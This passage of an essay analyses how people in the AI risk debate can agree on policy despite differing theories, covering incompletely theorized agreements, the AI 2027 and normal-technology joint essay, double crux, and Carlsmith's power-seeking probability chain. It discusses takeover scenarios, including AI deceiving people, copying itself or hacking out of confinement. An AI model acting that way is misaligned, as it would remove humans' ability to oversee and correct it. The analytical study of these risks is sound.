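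Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce, or modus vivendi. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought rulers had a duty to suppress heresy, so either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough. To tell a consensus from a truce, Rawls asked whether each group would keep supporting the arrangement if that group became dominant.

Sunstein contrasted his idea with Rawls's related one. He was mostly interested in people who agree on particular cases but disagree about general principles, while Rawls was more interested in people who agree on principles but disagree about particular cases.

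Suppose one person wants compulsory audits of AI companies because she fears losing control of AI, and another wants them because he fears biased hiring software. Their agreement is incompletely theorized. If both also believe, each for their own reasons, that no company may impose serious risks on the public without its consent, and would still believe it if their own side ran the government, they are closer to an overlapping consensus. If she would drop the audits for a total ban as soon as she had the votes, they have a truce. (Agreement about which considerations and options are legitimate, or meta-consensus, is different again, because it needs no shared choice at all.)

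### A proposal for AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using incompletely theorized agreements in AI policy. They wanted to bring together researchers working on existing problems, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about much more capable future systems. They thought such an agreement made sense when people were unlikely to settle a disagreement soon but urgently needed to act.

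They feared that politicians would treat a divided field as a set of rival interest groups. Their cautionary example was nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 between two leading figures, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, gave people a caricature of the field. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile defences did better by agreeing on concrete goals and building links with politicians and Soviet colleagues, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. They chose these examples to make a point, so the examples are weak evidence that unity was what mattered.

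Stix and Maas suggested four policies that both groups could support:

- norms for publishing research that other people could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation
- limits on using AI to monitor people and steer their behaviour.

Someone worried about the present and someone worried about the distant future could support the same law restricting surveillance by companies and governments. The first might want to limit current surveillance, while the second might fear that a government could use the same tools to make its values permanent.

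Stix and Maas also saw three weaknesses. An agreement like this can break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out when it stops applying. It can end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. And it can be so vague that it commits nobody to anything, as with the principle that developers should "ensure responsible AI development". They therefore advised people to agree on specific measures, such as certifying products that pass named safety tests.

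Later work has found more research problems shared by AI safety and AI ethics than laws supported by people in both fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) pairs topics that the two fields study under different names. For instance, ethicists' work on accountability and safety researchers' work on "scalable oversight" both deal with how people can reliably supervise complex systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. These shared problems are a reasonable place to start, but the researchers would still have to agree on a specific policy, such as a certificate with named tests.

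### What the authors of two opposed forecasts agreed on

The most detailed agreement of this kind in the AI dispute came from two groups of writers who had published rival accounts of the future in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. *AI as Normal Technology*, written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal but gradually.

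Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* because the word "normal" had misled some readers. Before an advance in the laboratory affects society, companies have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Better AI does little to speed up these steps. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly, and they told readers not to count a disappointing new model as evidence for their view. They also think that controlling AI doesn't require solving alignment and isn't especially hard.

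In July 2025 Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop with the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini turned this and other conversations into a draft, which both sides rewrote until they were satisfied. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

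The agreement is more convincing because Larsen and Kapoor were looking for points of disagreement. People who set out to find common ground can usually find some. However, only two of the five rival authors were present.

Many of the essay's eleven points mention "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply. The table sorts the points by kind and keeps the essay's numbering. The essay records no disagreement under points 8 to 10, so the table's entries for those points are based on the authors' wider views.

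| Kind | Both sides accept | Disagreement that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI (3) | How much a high score reveals about real jobs |
| Forecast | In 2029 AI may still fail at chores such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not exist (4) | Whether the failures end within about ten years or much later |
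| Forecast | AI will matter at least as much as the internet (5) | Whether something far more important follows quickly |
| Conditional | AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists (1) | How long that period will last |
| Conditional | Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal (2) | Whether anyone can build it in a laboratory, without long experience in the real world |
| Conditional | If AI improved rapidly in secret, that would be dangerous (11) | Whether AI that does AI research would cause an explosion of progress or run into other limits |
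| Policy | Alignment is unsolved, so fund research on it but do not rely on it alone (6) | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
| Policy | Do not let today's AI control critical systems (7) | Whether people should ever hand over such control |
| Policy | Require transparency and independent audits, and protect whistleblowers (8) | What should happen when a model fails an audit |
| Policy | Build technical expertise in government (9) | Whether officials should mostly watch for strong AGI or for effects on society |
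| Policy | Spreading useful AI through the economy is generally good (10) | How long the spread will remain gradual |

The shared forecasts are cautious, which makes them easier to agree on. The authors wrote that it was "possible" for AI to saturate the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Their underlying views differed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

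They also agreed about 2029 for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect strong AGI any time soon. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agreed "only barely", because their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035. When *AI 2027* came out, their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031. If the two groups had written the joint essay in April, Kokotajlo could not have signed that point. Stix and Maas called this kind of agreement brittle, and it will end on its own as the dates approach.

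It is easy to accept a conditional claim if you doubt the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor can readily accept that strong AGI would be abnormal if somebody deployed it within ten years, since they don't expect that to happen. But they also accepted that if it did happen, it would mean their view has "failed and/or is no longer useful". They thereby told their opponents what would prove them wrong, which people in this debate rarely do.

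The policies come closest to what Sunstein described. Both sides want companies to explain their safety measures and submit to outside audits, whatever each side expects an auditor to find. Point 6 also has support well beyond these authors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports agreement among contributors from around the world that critical research on managing AI's risks remained undone, though it adds that research might not be the main bottleneck.

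The authors could agree partly because they left out the hardest decisions. If an audit found that a very capable model was misaligned but that its other safeguards worked, Narayanan and Kapoor might let the company use it, whereas *AI 2027* predicts that such safeguards will fail as AI becomes superhuman. None of the eleven points concerns a pause, which Lifland was asking for a year later.

Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't regard this as a failure, because they think common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs. They expect even the easy measures to be hard to carry out. They also doubt that there is a sensible middle position between the two accounts, because each is a coherent explanation of how technology changes society and a mixture might contradict itself. Their doubt is a good argument for an incompletely theorized agreement, which lets people share a policy without blending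 their theories.

### How the shared forecasts have turned out

A year later, some of the forecasts look too cautious. By December 2026, AI had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, so the forecast that benchmarks would be saturated by 2027 or 2028 is on track or ahead of schedule.

The authors also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast has failed in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI announced, in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. Both sides were wrong about this. Opponents may overlook the same things, so their agreement doesn't necessarily make a forecast reliable.

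The prediction that AI would remain unreliable at simple things has held up better. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published "Humanity's First Exam", a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. An assistant that fails this often would be a poor substitute for a travel agent and would not be strong AGI. But the forecast was about the end of 2029, and a lot could change in those three years.

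The warning about secrecy is harder to assess. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report explaining that AI might start to drive its own improvement within a few years. The people who gave the warning wanted companies to release this kind of information, but one company's report doesn't show whether others withheld it.

### The missing quadrant

The normal technology view has also developed. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They charted opinions about AI by whether a person takes seriously its power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational habits.

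People who answer yes only to the question about AI's power think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues place many chief executives of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, whose main approach to safety is to slow the technology. People who answer yes only to the question about bottlenecks tend to defend existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both questions and think too few others do.

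Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example. An enthusiast says superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A sceptic replies that the real delay is in clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right, but would then ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

The chart sorts people by their premises, so it does not predict which policies they support. Executives who want to build superintelligence and campaigners who want to stop it are in the same corner. Similarly, the dominance and extinction camps share a forecast but draw opposite conclusions from it. The three authors also decided where to place everyone themselves, rather than using a survey.

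Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their attitude to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, more than their conclusion about it. In 2025 they said they hardly discussed it because it would not remove the bottlenecks outside the laboratory, though they acknowledged that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In 2026 measuring progress towards it was the first item on the new lab's research agenda. They say that AI has improved quickly at tasks where success is easy to check and much less at open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the results.

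In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn reported in "TasteVal" that Claude Opus 5.5 had chosen experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Choosing good experiments is a large part of research, though it isn't the same as writing a good paper. If results like this continue, Kapoor and colleagues will have to rely more on the claim that bottlenecks elsewhere would still slow everything down.

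### Critics who disagree about why AI is dangerous

The joint essay was written by people who disagreed about how fast AI will change the world but all took its abilities seriously. Agreement is harder between people who disagree about whether AI has serious abilities at all. In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström separates AI's critics into those who think it is dangerous because it is not intelligent enough and those who think it is dangerous because it is becoming too intelligent. He places himself in the second group.

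Critics who think AI is too weak worry about biased decisions on loans and jobs, false answers, and damage to human language. They often call language models "stochastic parrots". Critics who think AI is becoming too strong worry about mass unemployment and the loss of human control. Both groups distrust the leading companies and want far-reaching regulation, so Häggström used to think they should form a united front. He is now less confident that this is realistic.

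One of Häggström's reasons is that people find it hard to work together when they disagree about something as basic as whether the technology is too stupid or too clever. His stronger reason is that he thinks critics who keep belittling AI harm his cause. He wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and believes they will do so only under pressure from a public that understands how capable AI is becoming. His example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public because it was so good at hacking. He complains that even then some critics played down its abilities.

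He also thinks their arguments are poor. He writes that they usually offer none, or say that AI is only a lot of simple mathematical operations. He replies that a brain is only a lot of atoms, and it is intelligent. This refutes the claim that simple parts can never produce intelligence, but it doesn't show that today's methods will produce superintelligence. For that, he relies on the pace of recent progress.

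Like Häggström, Kagan-Kans (2026) complained in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left had largely refused to engage seriously with AI, although AI might affect billions of people's livelihoods.

People on the other side think stories about superintelligence are the obstacle. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies over copyright, complained in September 2026 about newspaper articles in which rogue AI escapes and designs a deadly virus. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he called such scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" and wrote that they do not help anyone find a realistic way to change policy. But he doesn't think AI is harmless or feeble. He thinks a catastrophe from badly aligned AI is much more likely than one from AI with evil intentions, and he finds it plausible that AI could hack its way out of confinement. Häggström might agree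 with both claims, so the two camps may be less separate than Häggström makes them sound.

The linguist Emily Bender is further from Häggström's position. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from the start. On this view, no single thing could be getting too clever, and Häggström's warnings help the companies sell their products. Yet Bender also opposes compromise with those companies. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, reject even the "middle ground" of people who recognise the harms of these systems but defend using them responsibly.

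People also disagree about money and attention. *Mind the Gap!* describes a "distraction argument" that concern about unlikely future disasters takes funding, talent and attention from harms that marginalised people are suffering now. This is a problem for an alliance even if both groups agree on the law, because each group's campaign may take resources from the other's.

Sunstein's account suggests why such an alliance is difficult. Campaigners have to give the public a reason to care, so they can't keep quiet about their deepest theories the way judges can when deciding a case. Sunstein noted that grand theories have driven many successful social movements. If one speaker at a rally says that AI may soon overpower humanity and the next says that it is glorified autocomplete, the audience may believe neither.

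How much this matters depends on the policy. Both groups could ask for audits of AI companies without discussing superintelligence. Agreeing on a treaty to prevent superintelligence would be harder, because its main justification is a danger that one group regards as a fantasy. Häggström's doubts are therefore well founded for the policy he most wants, but less so for the regulation both groups already support.

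### When majorities accept the premises and reject the conclusion

In the agreements described so far, people support one policy for different reasons. A group can also accept every reason for a policy and still reject the policy. Suppose three people agree that the world should stop building superintelligence if, and only if, it is near and people could not control it in time.

| | Superintelligence is near | It could not be controlled | Stop building it |
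|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Ana supports stopping because she thinks advanced AI is near and people could not control it. Ben agrees that it is near but sees no need to stop, because he thinks people could control it. Chloe doubts that people could control it, but she sees no need to stop because she thinks it is far away. Each person's views are consistent. Two of the three accept each premise, but the majority votes against stopping because only Ana accepts both.

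A group can accept, by majority vote, claims that can't all be true together. Theorists call this the discursive dilemma. It can happen whenever people vote on three or more such claims, provided that any smaller selection of them could be true together. *Paradoxes*, an introduction on the website of the London School of Economics, gives the example of a panel of climate experts. Most accept that emissions are above a certain level, most accept that emissions above that level will cause two degrees of warming, and most deny that the warming will happen.

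The group has to choose between two democratic procedures, which Pettit describes in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*. The members can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, in which case Ana, Ben and Chloe will stop. Or they can discuss the premises and then vote directly on the conclusion, in which case they will continue.

List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* compares the view that groups should decide only what to do and keep their reasons private with the view that they should also decide on their reasons together. An incompletely theorized agreement fits the first view. It avoids the dilemma because nobody votes on the premises, but the group then can't give a shared reason for its decision. The choice between the two views depends on how much a group needs shared reasons as well as decisions.

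Opinion polls that ask about each premise separately don't show how many people accept the whole argument. If 67% of people think that superintelligence is near and 67% think that it would be uncontrollable, the share who accept both claims could be anything from 34% to 67%. (The minimum for two claims is the sum of the percentages minus 100.) A campaigner therefore couldn't conclude from these figures that two-thirds of the public accept the case for stopping. The range widens as an argument gets longer. The case for a halt needs at least five premises, and even if 80% of people accepted each one, there might be nobody who accepted all five.

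People can agree on a policy without sharing a reason for it. If Ana wants audits of AI companies because she fears losing control of AI, Ben because he fears hackers, and Chloe because she has encountered biased hiring software, all three support audits, but only one holds each reason. A pollster who asked only about their reasons would miss their agreement. A campaigner who cited their unanimous support as proof that the public fears losing control of AI would be wrong about Ben and Chloe.

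Pollsters can avoid these mistakes by asking the same people about the premises and the policy, then reporting how many gave each combination of answers. The most interesting respondents would be those who accept both of Ana's premises but still don't want to stop. Some may be inconsistent, and others may think a halt would fail. Pollsters could ask a follow-up question to distinguish them.

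## Mapping a disagreement by hand: double crux, argument trees and chains of probabilities

Before pollsters can ask people about their premises, someone has to identify those premises. Two people who disagree can do this in conversation, or an analyst can diagram or list the premises and let others fill in their own probabilities.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches a method called double crux at its workshops. Two people who disagree look for a claim that one of them believes and the other doesn't, and that is a crux for both. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their mind about the original question. In CFAR's example, one person thinks middle-school students should wear uniforms and the other disagrees. Their double crux might be whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their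 clothes.

CFAR's handbook gives five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a matter of degree, as when one person thinks a claim is 60% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely.
2. Make it concrete. Define the terms, pick a specific test case and, where possible, discuss what somebody should do.
3. Look for a double crux. Each person lists their own cruxes alone, and then they compare lists.
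4. Check it. Each person imagines that the crux has gone against them and asks whether they would really change their mind.
5. Repeat. If the crux is still too vague to settle, look for another one underneath it, until there is something to research or test.

CFAR counts finding a double crux as progress even if the crux is still unsettled, because the two people now agree on what the answer depends on. The method also saves effort, because people know their own beliefs better than an opponent can guess them, but in an ordinary argument they have a reason to hide the weak points.

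Double crux requires both people to accept that they might be wrong. CFAR warns that an angry opponent may see a request to discuss underlying reasons as a trap, and describes the method as the opposite of a public political debate. It therefore suits a private conversation between colleagues better than a public debate between campaigners.

### A double crux about a pause

Suppose Maya wants to pause AI development and Luis doesn't. They start by agreeing to debate a specific proposal, a treaty between the United States and China that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power for three years.

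Each then lists what their position depends on. Maya would give up on the treaty if safety researchers couldn't make good use of three years, or if either country could break the ban in secret. Luis opposes the treaty because he expects China to cheat without getting caught. Their lists overlap on one claim, that inspectors would catch a banned training run before it finished. Maya believes this and Luis doesn't.

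When Luis imagines that inspectors could catch every cheat, he still dislikes the treaty, because he fears the ban would never end. So he had not found his crux after all. Maya suggests a clause that ends the ban after three years unless both governments renew it. Luis decides he would support this version if inspectors could catch cheats, and they now have a double crux.

To settle it, they could ask for an exercise in which one team of engineers tries to hide large training runs and another team looks for them using satellite images, electricity records and chip sales. They should say beforehand what result would change their minds. Maya might support the treaty if the second team found at least half of the runs, while Luis might want nine out of ten. If the team found seven out of ten, both would keep their original positions.

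### Evidence that it works

There is little evidence beyond testimony that double crux changes people's minds. CFAR wrote that even clumsy attempts "seem to produce a lot of marginal value", but reported no trial and asked readers to send in anecdotes. Duncan Sabien labelled the material "Preliminary/tentative" in *Double Crux*, the version for CFAR's handbook. When a commenter asked *How much will you bet that there aren't better strategies for resolving disagreement?*, a defender of the method cited personal experience and CFAR's experience. People who choose to attend a workshop on reasoning are probably more willing than most to change their minds, so their experience may not apply to others.

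Double crux may also help for some reason other than the search for a crux. One LessWrong reader of the essay *Double Crux: A Strategy for Resolving Disagreement* suggested that the method might work mainly because it gives people something to do other than win or lose. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning pairs of people to double crux or to a friendly conversation in which each tries to understand the other. If both groups changed their views equally often, the search for a crux would be adding nothing.

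### Beliefs without a single crux

The main objection to double crux is that many beliefs rest on several weak reasons. Someone might oppose a pause because it would probably be hard to enforce, would delay new medicines, could help China and might become permanent. If Maya refuted any one of these reasons, the others would remain.

CFAR replies that people in this position should say so and carry on. Each of them might have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient". The advice is sensible, but CFAR concedes most of the objection by giving it. A person who starts with all eight reasons would change their mind only after losing four of them, and their opponent might need to lose a different four. The two are no longer looking for one question to settle, and they need a way to keep track of many reasons at once.

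### Argument trees

An argument tree links each claim to the claims that bear on it. Cottier and Shah (2019) drew one for disagreements among alignment researchers in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. Many of the boxes contain a question, such as whether AI's abilities will grow in a sudden leap. Others contain scenarios, arguments or approaches to research. The arrows between boxes stand for evidence and loose connections, so a "yes" in one box can make the claim in another more likely without proving it. Because one box can feed into several others, the diagram is strictly speaking a network rather than a tree.

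One question is whether the first AI to match people at nearly all economically useful mental work will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Someone who says yes has more reason to think that a catastrophic failure would be hard to see coming, because such an agent might deceive people. That gives them more reason to want something close to a proof of alignment before anyone builds it. Someone who says no can be more comfortable relying on correcting mistakes along the way. Two researchers who favour different kinds of safety work can trace the arrows back to the question they answer differently.

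Cottier and Shah left out premises that were uncontroversial within the AI safety community, such as the idea that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Many sceptics reject those premises, so the diagram is much less useful for a dispute between a worried researcher and a sceptic. A LessWrong commenter noted that *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* also omitted deliberate misuse of AI, how careful developers would be, and when advanced AI would arrive. The diagram is of little use for mapping the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland about China and a pause.

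The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) extended this diagram. Its contributors reviewed the literature, consulted experts and added models of how AI might become highly capable, whether safety research would help, and how people might lose control of it. They also built software that could take probability estimates.

To add probabilities to a tree, a person has to say how likely each claim is for every combination of answers to the questions it depends on. Suppose (with invented figures) that Maya thinks there is a 60% chance that advanced AI will behave like a goal-pursuing agent. She puts the chance that a catastrophic failure would be hard to notice at 50% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Her overall probability that a failure would be hard to notice is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%. If Luis agrees with everything except the first figure, which he puts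 at 20%, he gets 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%. The software can then show how this one disagreement affects every later box.

The work grows quickly, however. A claim that depends on ten yes-or-no questions needs 1,024 separate probabilities, unless the modeller simplifies. The MTAIR team planned to finish the map and then collect figures from experts, and the 2022 report described an initial version of the software. Others have since tried to reduce the labour. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis from 2025, describes a system for turning written arguments into networks of probabilities, but admits that the extraction is imperfect and the validation preliminary. (Koçak and colleagues also automate the extraction of arguments, in their case from podcasts.)

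Maps also go out of date. In October 2021 another reader of the 2019 diagram began rebuilding it in software for calculating probabilities and found that some obvious arrows were missing. The reader then asked whether the diagram was still relevant to anyone's plans.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A chain of probabilities is simpler than a tree. The conclusion follows if every premise is true, and each premise is assigned a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The best-known chain in this dispute is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith then worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk.

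| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a flawed version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
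| 4. Some of this AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% but was not confident in it. His lowest and highest plausible figures gave results of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

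Progress in AI since 2021 has made the first premise look much more likely, but even if the first two premises were certain and the others kept their original figures, the product would be only 9.9%. Anyone who uses Carlsmith's chain but thinks the risk is much higher has to argue that alignment is harder than he thought, argue that people are less likely to prevent or contain a failure, or add scenarios outside the chain, as Carlsmith did when he suggested raising his total by a percentage point or two.

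### Newer ways to divide up the risk

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from four ways humanity might survive. Scientists might never manage to build extremely powerful AI. Humanity might ban it. Powerful AI might have goals that leave people unharmed. Or people might reliably detect and disable any AI that threatens them. Humanity perishes only if all four layers of protection fail, so the chance of disaster is the product of the four chances of failure, each calculated assuming the earlier layers have failed.

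Someone who gives each layer a 50% chance of working gets a 6.25% chance of disaster. An optimist who gives each layer 90% gets 0.01%, while a pessimist who gives each layer 10% gets about 66%. The optimist's probability for each layer is nine times the pessimist's, but their estimates of disaster differ by a factor of 6,561.

People with the same estimate may rely on different layers. One of the paper's examples is an "alignment fan" who gives scientific barriers a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, for a 21.6% chance of disaster. Someone who swapped the ban and alignment figures would also get 21.6%. The first person would want to invest in alignment, and perhaps in treating AI systems well so that they have less reason to fight people, while the second would want to campaign for a ban.

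Cappelen and colleagues point out that an accident could persuade the world to ban dangerous AI, so safety work that prevents accidents might make a ban less likely. People who are counting on a ban may therefore have a reason to prefer making companies pay for harm afterwards over licensing models in advance. Cappelen and colleagues add that this doesn't mean people should let any particular accident happen.

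Critics disputed both the structure and the contents. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argued that someone with no idea how well the layers work should estimate a higher risk than they might at first, because of how the layers relate to each other. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argued that Cappelen and colleagues had not shown that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. This objection mainly concerns whether alignment would protect people, so someone could accept it and still use the four layers with a higher figure for alignment.

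In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe separate pathways to disaster, including AI that pursues the wrong goals, people who misuse AI, careless organisations and competitive pressure. For each pathway, they ask what would have to go wrong and which barriers could stop it. They decline to give a probability, and they think multiplying the same factors together for every pathway hides important differences. For instance, humanity could lose its influence gradually by handing over more and more decisions, without any single disaster.

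Their approach is fairer to someone who thinks AI will never seek power but fears that terrorists will use it. That person would assign a very low probability to Carlsmith's chain and could look complacent. But the approach doesn't use numbers, so two people can't calculate how much each of their disagreements matters.

### Dividing up a gap between two estimates

If two people fill in the same chain, they can work out how much each premise contributes to their disagreement. In this invented example, A's overall probability is 0.504 and B's is 0.048.

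| Premise | A | B | A's figure divided by B's | Share of the gap | B's total with A's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 17% | 0.072 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 29% | 0.096 |
| Third | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 53% | 0.168 |

A's total is 10.5 times B's, because 1.5 × 2 × 3.5 = 10.5. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each premise's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 10.5. For the third premise, that is 0.544 ÷ 1.021, or 53%. (The shares add up to 99% because of rounding.)

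With simple subtraction, the third premise's share of the gap would depend on who changes their figure. If B adopts A's figure, B's total rises by 0.12, or 26% of the gap, but if A adopts B's, A's total falls by 0.36, or 79%. On the logarithmic scale, the share is 53% either way.

No premise alone explains the disagreement. Even if B fully accepted A's probability for the third premise, B's total would be only a third of A's. But B may still have a crux. If B would support a pause once the risk passed 10%, persuading B on the third premise alone would be enough, whereas persuading B on the second alone would leave B's total just short, at 9.6%. A and B should therefore ask which premise would change the decision as well as which contributes most to the gap.

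All of this assumes that A and B understand the premises the same way. If A takes "disempowered" to mean that AI runs the economy and B takes it to mean that nearly everyone is dead, a difference in definitions will appear in the calculation as a difference in forecasts.

### Does splitting a claim make it look less likely?

A long chain of premises tends to produce a small probability. Ten premises at 90% each give only 35% when multiplied together. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the error this can cause the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith lists three ways it can happen.

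When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may fail to imagine that the earlier premises are true. Suppose AI developers are equally likely to be careless or careful. Careless developers have a 90% chance of releasing dangerous AI and a 90% chance of failing to contain it, while for careful developers both figures are 10%. Each failure has a 50% chance overall, so someone who treats them as unrelated will multiply 50% by 50% and get a 25% chance of both. The right answer is 41%, because a dangerous release is evidence that the developers are careless, which makes a failure of containment more likely.

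People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the final probability. The conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that Carlsmith's second premise requires. Carlsmith therefore regarded his figure as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

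He replied that a short argument has the opposite problem, because it can hide how many things have to happen. Some events do require many conditions. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent. Giving the long version to one group and the short version to another would be more informative.

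The bias can also exaggerate the risk. Suppose someone says that humanity will survive only if it solves alignment, prevents misuse, avoids an AI-driven war, keeps control of its institutions and shares the benefits fairly. If each has an 80% chance, humanity's chance of survival is only 33%. Splitting an outcome into several conditions makes it look less likely, so it is worth doing the calculation for both survival and catastrophe.

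### Mapping the sceptics' arguments

Researchers worried about AI risk built most of these maps, and they tended to ask sceptics which premise they rejected. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) instead sets out three of the sceptics' own arguments as numbered premises and assesses each one.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In their version, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies keep the focus on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They ask whether each effect is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find little evidence that such talk is a distraction. California's governor, for instance, signed bills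 on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs.

The "human frailty argument" is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as greed and carelessness. Its defenders conclude that society, which already has good reasons to tackle these failings, doesn't need to spend much on studying scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study those scenarios to find out which failings matter most. If a defender counts every possible mistake as human frailty, the argument becomes trivial.

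The "checkpoints argument" is that humans will have many opportunities to stop a dangerous AI, by declining to build it, refusing to give it weapons, or turning it off. Swoboda and colleagues think that anyone relying on the later checkpoints underestimates a superintelligence, which could copy itself or hack into the systems it needs. They consider the decision not to build it more promising, but only if people can recognise the danger in time and cooperate. They note that no leading lab joined the six-month pause that campaigners asked for in 2023.

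Setting the arguments out this way shows that they concern different things. The distraction argument is about where attention should go, so a person could accept it and still agree with all of Carlsmith's probabilities. The checkpoints argument bears on those probabilities, especially on whether people would contain a failure, but it concludes only that humans *can* prevent a catastrophe, and someone could agree with that while thinking they probably won't.

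The reconstruction of the distraction argument is stricter than it needs to be. It puts four effects in one premise, but a sceptic could make the same argument with any one of them. Requiring all four makes the argument easier to reject, much as adding steps to a chain of probabilities makes a disaster look less likely. Swoboda and colleagues partly avoid this problem by assessing each effect separately.

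They also say that they cared more about producing a plausible version of each argument than about the exact views of individual sceptics. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. A good check on their fairness would be to ask the sceptics they quote, such as Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, which of the numbered premises they would change.

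## What podcast transcripts and surveys show about where the sides part

Mapping a debate by hand is slow, and the result depends on who does it. Koçak and colleagues instead used language models to analyse the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, entrepreneurs and other public figures. They found that guests' disagreements about existential risk are mostly about forecasts and causes.

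### From interviews to root divergences

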